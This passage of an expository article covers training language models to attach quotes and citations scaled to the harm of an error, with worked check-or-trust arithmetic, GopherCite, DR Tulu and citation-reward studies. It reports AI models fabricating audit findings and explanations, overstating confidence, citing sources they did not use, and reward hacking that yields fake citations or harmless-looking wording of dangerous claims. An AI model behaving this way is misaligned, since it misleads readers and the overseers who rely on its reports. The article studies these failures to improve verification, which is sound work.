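# Training language models to support their claims in proportion to the cost of an error

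## What checking a claim costs and when it is worth paying

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards so that it answers questions, a stage called post-training. People use these models to look up facts, summarise documents and draft work that others will act on. Some of the models' statements are false, so a reader must either trust a statement or spend effort checking it.

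Developers can make claims easier to check by training a model to attach support to them. A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false. Support is whatever the model attaches so that a reader can check the claim, such as a quote, a source, or a derivation. Producing support takes effort, and most claims do not matter much, so attaching the same amount to every claim would be wasteful. Matching means giving more support to claims where an error would do more harm, so that the checks worth making are easy enough that people make them. Whether models can learn this is an empirical question, but we can work out what they would have to learn with fairly simple arithmetic about checks.

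### Why the errors are hard to spot

A model writes its false sentences in the same confident tone as its true ones. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which experimenters planted absurd phrases in documents and asked a model to find them. Given large batches, the model returned well-organised findings that it had made up, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "pogo stick equation". The invented phrases matched the style of the planted ones, so the report had the same form as a successful one.

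Everyday errors are less striking and harder to catch. In a hand check of 50 conversations for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 12 responses contained factual claims and 9 of those had at least one error, mostly plausible ones such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. In two cases, the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate an error rate, and models do much better on plain factual questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that about 96% of the first answers from 14 models were correct. But a reader can't tell from that rate which answers are wrong.

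Readers also can't assume that a whole answer is correct because the parts they checked were. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) documents one incident in which a model surrounded accurate tables of figures with fabricated explanations. Length isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

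### The steps of a check

The verification cost of a claim is the time, skill and money a reader needs to find out whether it is right. The work can be split into four steps: finding the claim, finding its source, reading the source, and judging whether it supports the claim.

Finding the claim takes some care, because one sentence often contains several claims with a single citation. Attribution links a claim to the source that is supposed to support it, so that a reader can find the source. This step takes little effort when the link works, and it exposes fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist. Detecting an unsupported citation, where the work is real but does not say what the claim says, requires someone to read the work and judge whether it supports the claim. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) likewise argues that in research, a paper attached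 to a claim establishes nothing until someone has read it, and that a judgement that takes an expert minutes may take a novice days.

A bare link helps the reader open a source but not review it. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who built a tool for inspecting cited answers, observe in *Attribution Gradients* that readers can learn almost nothing about the underlying evidence from a citation number. They rate opening the source as low effort and reviewing it as moderate effort, and the work increases when the source cites another work for the point.

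An exact quote gives the person checking a claim less to read. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) timed annotators as they checked summaries of news stories. They took 31 seconds per claim when citations pointed to whole passages, 14 when they pointed to short spans of text, and 9 when they pointed to still shorter spans, each tied to a particular claim. The 14-second figure is for an older system, *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), whose own evaluation had reported a similar saving of almost 50%. News is easy material, though, and in law or medicine, judging whether the source supports the claim may well take longer than reading it.

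Guan's system guarantees that every sentence leads to a real stretch of source text, but checking a claim still requires judging whether that text supports it. The model may have misread the passage or filled in the wrong name or date. Annotators found that about 11% of the claims were not fully supported.

### What the producer pays

Supporting claims also makes answers longer, takes more computation and sometimes reduces accuracy. Guan's summaries needed roughly eight times the computation of a plain summary and 65 more seconds of machine time. A reader who saves 22 seconds on each claim they check makes up that extra time after three claims, but a reader who checks nothing saves no time.

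*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested six kinds of document work from financial services. Requiring a model to cite its sources and state its confidence raised the time per run from 9.7 to 11.9 seconds and lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 94.8%. But it also cut the share of output that a reviewer had to inspect to keep remaining errors under 1% from 100% to 49%, although the 1% limit held in only 17 of 20 configurations. When a tool gives no hint of where its errors are, the reviewer has to check everything, which is the situation lawyers have in mind when they argue that checking cancels the savings from AI. Ahuja's reviewer sorted the output by stated confidence, so the reduction in review can't be attributed to the citations alone.

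*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) stresses that the producer does the work once, while every reader has to work again. Spending a minute of machine time on a quote is therefore well worth it for a thousand careful readers, but not for one casual reader. When claims come without support, checking them can take far more resources than producing them. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, estimates that the cheapest models produce an article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent needs over 20 cents to fact-check it.

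### The check-or-trust rule

A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *C* the cost of checking. *L* measures the stakes: the harm that follows if a claim is wrong and someone acts on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check catches 90% of errors. The reader can check the claim by comparing it with a quoted passage, which costs $3 of their time, or by reading the whole source, which costs $50.

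| Loss if the error stands | Average loss a check prevents | $3 check of the quote | $50 reading of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.25 | does not pay | does not pay |
| $500 | $22.50 | pays | does not pay |
| $50,000 | $2,250 | pays | pays |

The quote matters most in the middle row. Without it, the reader sensibly checks nothing and has an expected loss of $25. With it, they spend $3 on checking and their expected loss falls to $2.50. At $50,000 they would have read the source anyway, so the quote saves them $47 of effort but catches no additional errors. At $50 the quote is worth nothing to them and whatever the producer spent on it is wasted, which is why support should match the cost of an error.

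An error rate of 5% is realistic for a good model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that, on questions about fresh news, Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 answers and GPT-5 about one in 7. With $500 at stake, spending $50 to read the source is worthwhile only if more than 11% of answers are wrong, so checking makes sense for GPT-5's answers but not for Gemini's.

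The example overstates the value of the quote because it assumes that a glance catches as many errors as a full reading. Quick checks often miss particular kinds of error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of someone who checks only the last digit of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. They will reject 138 but accept 137. Similarly, someone who checks only the quote can miss a retraction in the next paragraph of the source.

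Suppose the quote check catches only 60% of errors. It is still not worth its cost when an error would lose $50, but it still is at $500, where it prevents $15 of loss on average. At $50,000, the quote check prevents $1,500 and the full reading prevents $2,250, so the full reading is worth the extra $47. A more expensive check is worth choosing only if the number of extra errors it catches, times the loss from each, exceeds its extra cost, a general condition that *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives for chains of AI agents. With these numbers, the reader should switch from the quote check to the full reading at a loss of about $3,100.

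Some evidence suggests that quicker checks miss more errors. *HoT* (2025) tests a method in which the model highlights the facts its reasoning draws on. Highlights cut the time that 63 students took to judge an answer from 62 to 47 seconds, but also cut the share of wrong answers they caught from 72% to 55%. If 5% of answers are wrong and the students' time is worth an illustrative $60 an hour, the 15 seconds saved outweigh the extra missed errors only when an error costs less than about $29. That threshold is a little too low, because the calculation ignores that highlights also led students to reject fewer correct answers.

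Readers can also choose how long to spend checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches a draft for an error and stops when another minute of looking is likely to save less than a minute. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but loses the worker 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the worker should look for about 9 minutes if 5% of drafts are wrong and about 12 minutes if 10% are. Errors slip through in 0.85% of drafts either way. A more accurate model therefore saves the worker time without reducing the errors that remain, whereas halving the time it takes to find an error roughly halves them. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but it is a good reason to care about how well a model supports its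 claims as well as how accurate they are.

The rule has to specify whose loss it counts. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, separate what a mistake costs the worker from what it costs the institution. An employee who stands to lose $50 from an error that costs the firm $50,000 is in the top row of the table and has no reason to check. Huang et al. also point out that catching an error saves the full loss only if someone can then correct it, so they discount for failed corrections and subtract the cost of redoing the work.

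### What a model can do as the stakes rise

A claim needs no support when little is at stake. Naming a source takes a few words and saves the reader a search. An exact quote takes more work to produce but spares the reader most of the reading. A derivation, meaning the steps of a calculation or argument, is for claims that no document states outright, and it is easy to check only for a reader with the skill to follow it.

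The remaining option is abstention, where the model declines to answer. This leaves the whole job to the reader, which is sometimes right. In the example above, with $50,000 at stake, a check that catches 90% of errors still leaves an expected loss of $250. If a specialist could reliably settle the question for $200, the model would serve the reader better by declining and referring them to the specialist. Too much abstention makes a model useless, so researchers report errors together with coverage, the share of questions a model answers. If a model gets 5 of 100 questions wrong, and 4 of those errors are among the 20 answers it is least sure of, declining those 20 questions lowers coverage to 80% and leaves one error in 80 answers.

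Choosing between a bare claim, a quote and abstention requires an estimate of *p*, and a badly calibrated model gives a wrong one. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. On a chart-reading quiz, Sánchez recorded an average stated confidence of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 84% of the time, and 89% for Claude Fable 5, which was right 97% of the time. Someone relying on stated confidence would have checked Claude's answers instead of Gemini's, even though Gemini was wrong more often. With $500 at stake, the $50 reading would not seem worth paying for at the 2% error rate implied by Gemini's confidence, but it is worth paying for at the actual rate of 16%.

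A model can rank its claims well by how likely they are to be correct and still badly misjudge those likelihoods. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least even odds of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems that survived an audit was 62%, but it solved 9, or 10%. Yet when a problem it solved was paired with one it did not, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time. A reader can use such a ranking to decide what to check first, but to decide when to stop, they must first test the model on a sample of similar work, as Ahuja did. Even with such a test, the ranking has to be usable, and when Ahuja's models summarised real company filings, their confidence separated correct claims from incorrect ones barely better than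 chance.

In Lijo's model, underestimating *p* wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33 once the time spent fixing missed errors is counted. One who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. Post-training may contribute to the misjudgment. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences distorts a model's internal probabilities.

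### Where the stakes come from

A model also needs an estimate of *L*. Sometimes the user indicates it by mentioning that a filing is due tomorrow or that a patient is waiting. A test can state it through a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above a set threshold *t*. Usually the model has to infer the stakes from the question. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people deciding whether to accept, verify or discard what they read, estimates the stakes from the subject. Its weights, drawn from surveys of trust in AI, are 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for casual explanations. Subject is a crude guide, because a nurse who is about to give someone a drug can ask about the dose in the same words as a novelist.

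## GopherCite: training a model to quote its evidence

Efforts to train models to attach quotes that a reader can check go back largely to GopherCite, a system DeepMind published in March 2022. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), to answer a factual question and back the answer with an exact quote from a web page. The system is now dated, and many current models quote accurately when asked to. But developers still face the two problems that GopherCite separated: making sure that a quote is real, and making sure that it supports the claim.

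### How the system produces a quote

Every GopherCite answer consists of a claim, the title of a document, and a quote from that document, in that order, with special markers around each part. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence listing the characters and "their talking Great Dane".

The markers let a program control the wording of the quote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by scoring every token in its vocabulary. GopherCite can pick any token while writing the claim, but once it opens a quote, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage in the documents it was given, until the model closes the quote. This is called constrained sampling. If the page says "founded in 1828" and the model has quoted "founded in", it cannot write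 "1830" next unless "founded in 1830" also appears in its documents.

After brief training, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint. The constraint was also an unfinished prototype, so in later training the researchers instead reduced the model's reward when it misquoted, gave a wrong title, omitted the quote, or quoted very little.

The system finds documents by sending the user's question unchanged to Google Search. It then writes up to 64 candidate answers, each based on one of the top results, and shows the user the best one. It does not filter out unreliable pages.

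### What a program can check and what needs a person

A program can easily catch invented quotes by comparing each quote with its source letter by letter, but a person still has to judge whether the quote supports the claim. The GopherCite evaluation included baselines that paired correct answers with real quotes. Raters accepted only 3.5% of these answers as good and supported when the quote was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19% when it was the article's first sentence, and 83.5% when it was a paragraph that a person had picked out as evidence.

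It is a mistake to rely on a language model's judgement to check that quoted words appear in the cited source. In one test in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed the page number in a legal citation that quoted a court on analysing statements "in context". The new page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos and did not contain the quoted words. GPT-5 accepted the citation, which a simple text search would have rejected.

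Menick and colleagues had raters judge whether each response was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. A supported answer came with a quote that was enough to convince the rater, without any outside information, that the whole answer was true. Raters then chose the better of two responses. One instruction was to favour answers that "make you read less", for example because the evidence was shorter. The training therefore directly rewarded answers that were easier to check, as well as good evidence. The researchers took training data only from raters who agreed with the researchers' own judgements at least 85% of the time.

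### Training on the ratings

No suitable training examples existed, so the researchers showed Gopher a few sample answers and had it generate tens of thousands more. Raters picked the answers that were both plausible and supported. The researchers then trained Gopher to imitate about 5,000 of these, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Next they trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, on about 33,000 comparisons by human raters. It learned to predict which of two responses a rater would prefer, and whether a response was plausible and supported. Its input was the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page, so it had the same information as a user who reads only the quote. GopherCite's score therefore did not fall when it left out an important qualification in the sentence after the quote.

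The researchers used the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they trained GopherCite to give answers that scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. In reranking, they generated many answers to the same question without changing GopherCite and kept the highest-scoring one.

They tested the results on 115 questions from Natural Questions, which collects queries that people typed into Google, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

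| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 75% (of 64) | 67% (of 16) |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the gap between 80% and 75% could be chance, but the gain from reranking is too large to be. On Natural Questions, choosing the best of 64 answers added 30 points to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning alone added 10. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

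Reranking requires extra computation for every question, because the system generates 64 answers to deliver one. An operator could match effort to stakes by generating a few answers to a casual question and many to a serious one, although each extra candidate improves the result less than the last.

### Declining the least certain questions

GopherCite also uses the reward model to decide when to abstain. If its best answer scores below a set threshold, it replies "I don't know". When the researchers set the threshold so that the system answered 70% of questions, the share of good answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. Choosing which questions to decline by reward score worked better than choosing by the probability the model gave to its answer.

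Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the full system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the threshold, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. If "I don't know" does neither good nor harm, declining is worthwhile only when a bad answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On ELI5, the system loses about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, so that ratio only needs to exceed about 0.6.

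An operator can therefore set a high threshold for a medical service and a low one for a quiz app, without retraining the model. This is an early, crude way to make a model respond to stakes. A person has to choose one threshold in advance for every question, because nothing in the system estimates how much harm an error would do. Raising the threshold only makes the system decline more often. It doesn't add a second quote or a fuller explanation to claims that matter more. The score also predicts whether raters will approve of an answer, not whether the answer is true.

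### A supported claim can be false

Menick and colleagues showed the difference between supported and true answers using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When raters saw GopherCite's answers with their quotes, they judged 59% plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without quotes, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22% both true and informative. The original Gopher scored 21% on this second measure, so learning to quote barely raised the score.

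When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". The quote is exact and the page is accurate. Raters marked the answer as supported, although their comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true. The error is partly due to the requirement to quote evidence. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote for the correct answer. Many other negative claims are hard to support for the same reason. A model would need evidence about the occupation of every president to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotes.

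Comparing a claim with its quote is a good way to catch claims that go beyond the source, but it can't catch errors that are also in the source. The reader has to judge the source separately, and this may matter most where the stakes are high. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested models that search the web and measured how often they cited unsuitable sources. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high on topics that affect people's health or money as on other topics.

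OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published three months before GopherCite, did better on TruthfulQA. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to use a simple text browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. The quote command worked only on text from the current page, so WebGPT, like GopherCite, had a mechanical check on its quotes. It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. It could search several times and combine several quotes, whereas GopherCite searched once and used a single quote. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. These scores are not strictly comparable with GopherCite's because the two systems had different raters.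 Nakano and colleagues credit part of WebGPT's truthfulness to instructions that favoured trustworthy sources. They also warn that their method, like GopherCite's, encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

### A quote need not be the reason for the answer

GopherCite writes its claim before it chooses a quote. It has already read the page, so the passage may well have informed the claim. But the model may also have drawn the answer from its original training and then found a passage to match. Menick and colleagues say they did nothing to ensure that the quote was the reason for the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model relied on that source. They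 estimate that up to 57% of citations are not faithful.

Later experiments suggest lower rates, at least for small models. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the documents and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original date must have answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims, depending on the model, and more often when the false date was further from the true one. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims taken from the documents. A standard automatic check of whether the source supports the claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

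Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed which source a model cited without changing its answer. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. Citations switched in this way for roughly one claim in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers did not reduce this rate.

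How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the quote. Readers who judge the passage for themselves are weighing the source's evidence, which is equally good however the model found it, but those who take a citation to mean that the model looked the answer up may be wrong. Also, if a model settles on a claim and then searches for a page that agrees, finding one is weak evidence, because almost any claim has a page somewhere on the web that agrees with it.

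### What later work did with exact quotes

Because checking the wording is so easy, a model can be trained on that check alone, without raters. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) scored answers by the share of their 25-character stretches that appear word for word in Wikipedia. They generated several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one when the lengths were similar. For a small Llama 2 model, the average score rose from 35% to 55%, with no loss of answer quality on their measures. The method needs no search engine, because the model quotes from memory. But the score doesn't measure whether the quoted words support the point, and a model can build a false sentence out of genuine fragments.

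Quoting from memory is also less reliable than quoting from a document. *GRACE* (2026), a study of questions about Canadian law, compared two small models with and without the text of the statute. Both produced many more untraceable quotes without it.

A model can also misquote a document it has been given, although training helps a great deal. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested a system that quotes parents' concerns from interview transcripts. Fine-tuning raised the share of exact quotes from 25% to 81%, on a test set of only ten transcripts. Without this training, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95% and GPT-5.4 only 47%, but the instructions did not ask for exact quotes, so the gap may reflect how each model interpreted the request.

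Longer passages are harder to quote exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce a particular passage exactly, with the right beginning and end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed this for 56% of contract clauses. The researchers also tried a constraint much like GopherCite's on three small models, which copied an average of 52% of passages correctly with or without it. The constraint ensures that the words come from the source, but the model can still start in the wrong place or stop too late. Adding a component that learned when to start and stop copying raised the average to 70%. Fine-tuning the models on the task raised it to 91%, and combining the two raised it to 95%.

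This standard is stricter than most readers need. A quote that is one sentence too long fails the test, though the extra sentence takes only a few seconds to read. Ending a quote just before an exception is much worse, because it can make a false claim look supported.

The model also has to find the right passage. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, gave two small models separate scores for choosing the right document and for choosing the right passage within it. With their best method on a set of general factual questions, one model scored 81 out of 100 for documents and 62 for passages. On biomedical questions, it scored only 49 and 24. The method let the model write an approximate quote, then replaced it with the closest matching text from the document. On the general questions, this worked better than forcing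 each word to match the document as the model wrote it.

Requiring a quote can also make a model abstain for the wrong reason. The system of Yeginbergen and colleagues retried when it failed to produce a valid quote, and declined to answer if every attempt failed. It declined around 40% of the general questions, possibly because many of the documents contained no sentence that stated the answer outright. Those refusals depend on how the source is worded, and are as likely for a trivial question as for a dangerous one.

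For the strongest models, quoting exactly is now easier than choosing quotes that fully support a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical guidelines and found that Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of them, so for most claims the reader still had to go back to the guideline.

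## Rewarding citations that are checked and citations that are not

GopherCite learned from a reward model that predicted which answers human raters would approve. Newer systems replace most of the human rating with a second language model that reads each cited source during training and checks whether it supports the claim. Much post-training includes no such check, so an invented reference may receive as much reward as a real one.

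### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2026) built it from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, most written by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on its own reports. Each citation points to a search snippet instead of a whole page.

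The main reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model wrote for each question and revised as training went on. The citation reward came on top of it. To compute it, a judge model splits the report into claims and scores each one. The parts are:

- **Valid identifiers (*V*):** the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent retrieved. Inventing an identifier lowers this share.
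- **Recall (*r*):** 1 if the snippets cited for a claim fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they do not. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim gets 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
- **Precision (*p*):** 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

Each claim's score is 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. The reward is 0.6 times the average claim score plus 0.4 times *V*.

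Suppose a report on an imaginary drug makes three claims, all of which need a citation.

| Claim | What the model cites | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators approved the drug in 1998 | A snippet that gives the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adults can take up to 40 mg a day | A snippet that gives this limit for hospital patients only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The drug is safe to take with blood thinners | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

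The average score is 0.56 and both identifiers are valid, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73.

If the model attached an invented identifier to the third claim, only two of its three identifiers would be valid and the reward would fall to 0.60. If it instead attached a real snippet about something else, the claim would still score 0 and the reward would stay at 0.73. The formula therefore penalises a fabricated citation but not an irrelevant one, which earns the same reward as no citation. For a reader, an irrelevant citation is worse than none, because it takes time to check and may make the claim look better founded than it is.

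### Weighting claims by the harm of an error

This formula doesn't account for how much harm a false claim would do. The judge's decision about whether a claim needs a citation comes closest, but it is yes or no, so the approval date counts as much as the advice about blood thinners. The rubric separates points that are critical to the answer from background, but a point can be critical without being dangerous to get wrong.

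Suppose we give the date a weight of 1, the dose 4 and the blood thinners 5, and take a weighted average of the claim scores. The table compares four versions of the report, all with the same partial support for the dose.

| Version of the report | DR Tulu's reward | Reward with harm weights |
|---|---|---|
| Date cited, blood thinners uncited | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Date uncited, blood thinners cited | 0.73 | 0.86 |
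| Date cited, blood-thinner claim left out | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Both cited | 0.93 | 0.92 |

DR Tulu's formula scores the first two versions equally, although the second is much more useful to a patient. It also gives the model little reason to look for a source on blood thinners, since finding one adds only 0.03 more to the score than dropping the claim. With the weights, the difference is 0.08.

Developers could probably add such weights with little extra work, because the judge already evaluates every claim and could grade its potential harm at the same time. But the judge may not grade harm well, and a model in training might learn to word dangerous claims so that they look harmless.

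### What the training achieved

Shao and colleagues tested the citations of their model, DR Tulu, on 100 questions about scientific literature. Between the end of imitation training and the end of reinforcement learning, its citation precision rose from 65 to 91 out of 100 and its citation recall from 52 to 72. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial agent, scored 77 and 43. A system that runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps did slightly better than DR Tulu, with 92 and 81, so this kind of training is not the only way to get good citations. But DR Tulu cost about 0.2 cents per question, while the other two cost well over a dollar.

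It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. The researchers switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because its effect had levelled off and the calls to the judge slowed training down. They switched it back on for the last 650 steps because citation performance had dropped. In a side experiment, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The average scores across four benchmarks were almost the same (60.6 with it, 61.2 without), but both runs had already had 650 steps of the reward, so the experiment didn't test training without it from the start. The later drop suggests that a model's citations can get worse if the reward stays off for long enough.

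A model can also get this reward by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always agrees with its source. Copied sentences are easy to check, but a string of them may not answer the question. The model that writes the rubric compares several reports on the same question, so it can detect copying and add a criterion against it.

The test closest to a high-stakes use had 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, which bear on whether a patient could receive a particular gene therapy. Systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini gave more of the correct facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive on how well the cited sources supported its statements. Shao and colleagues told the judge to be lenient when only a source's title was available, and to count the source as support if the title suggested that the paper was likely to be relevant. A title seldom shows what a mutation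 does, so a doctor would need a stricter check.

### Rewarding corrections and source-finding

*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for finding its own citation errors. The model drafts an answer, labels each citation and rewrites the answer. The label "mismatch" means the source does not support the sentence, and "irrelevance" means the source supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the user's question. The model gains a point for each correct label and loses one for each wrong label, averaged over the citations. It earns more if its citations and its answer both reach a set standard, and if the rewrite is at least as good as the draft in both respects.

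On one set of long-answer questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 84.9 out of 100 on a combined measure of citation precision and recall, compared with 81.5 for the best earlier method using the same starting model. The reward for labelling may be more useful for matching support to the cost of an error than this small gain suggests, because a model that can identify its weak citations could point them out to the reader.

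*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model only for finding a source. The model receives a passage from a published computer science paper with one citation hidden. It searches an index of scholarly papers and earns 1 if it picks the paper that was cited, and 0 otherwise. Training on 350 passages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 49% to 60% on 299 newer passages. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, reached 72% without this training.

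This reward is easy to compute because a program only has to compare two identifiers. The model also can't fabricate a citation, since it must choose from papers it has retrieved. But the reward measures agreement with the author, who may have cited a poor source or picked one of several good ones. Choi and colleagues leave the question of whether the paper supports the claim to a separate check. FineRef and ATTRICITE, like DR Tulu, give a trivial claim the same weight as a dangerous one.

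### How much text a citation should cover

A developer who rewards citations also has to decide how much text each one should point to. Guan's annotators checked claims faster when the cited spans were shorter, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that models often cite badly when they have to cite single sentences.

Researchers divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four open models to answer questions and cite blocks by number. The models always saw the whole document. Bigger blocks contain more evidence, so they compared only claims whose citations covered about the same total number of sentences. Moving from the smallest blocks they could compare to the best size raised the combined citation score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The best size was 4 or 8 sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons and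 larger in the other four. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

One reason is that a single sentence often depends on its neighbours. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III, and the text around it explains the relationship that the claim is about. When the model chose from single sentences, it cited the one with the name, which did not support the claim on its own. When the sentences were grouped into one block, the model cited the block, which contained all the evidence.

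But part of the gain comes from the scoring. A block counts as relevant if any of it is relevant. If only one of eight sentences is useful, precision is 100% when they are cited as one block and 12.5% when they are cited separately, even though the reader has the same amount to read. Recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the results for their two largest models, recall also peaked at eight sentences, so some of the improvement is real.

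They did not measure how long people took to check the citations. While labelling 200 claims to test the automatic judge, it seemed to them that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with blocks of 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. Guan's faster checking times came from a system that first selected the evidence and then wrote each sentence from it. Short citations probably work well when the model writes from them, but less well when it has to pick out isolated sentences as it answers.

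The best length also depends on the task. For one large model, blocks of 16 sentences worked best for government reports, and blocks of 4 worked best for questions that combined facts from different places. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose one length for each type of task. On the other half, citation scores were 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. A developer who wants better support for high-stakes claims should therefore choose a passage long enough to settle the claim, even if a shorter one is available.

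### What happens when nobody checks

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. If the people or models scoring answers prefer those with sources but never look the sources up, training could teach a model to fabricate citations. Naboulsi (2026) tested predictions of this account in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

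The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 300 in each field. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 have no correct citation. Naboulsi put them to twelve versions of open models, which answered without a search engine. The versions came from three model families, each at four stages: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after training to imitate example answers; the model after training on preferences; and the final release.

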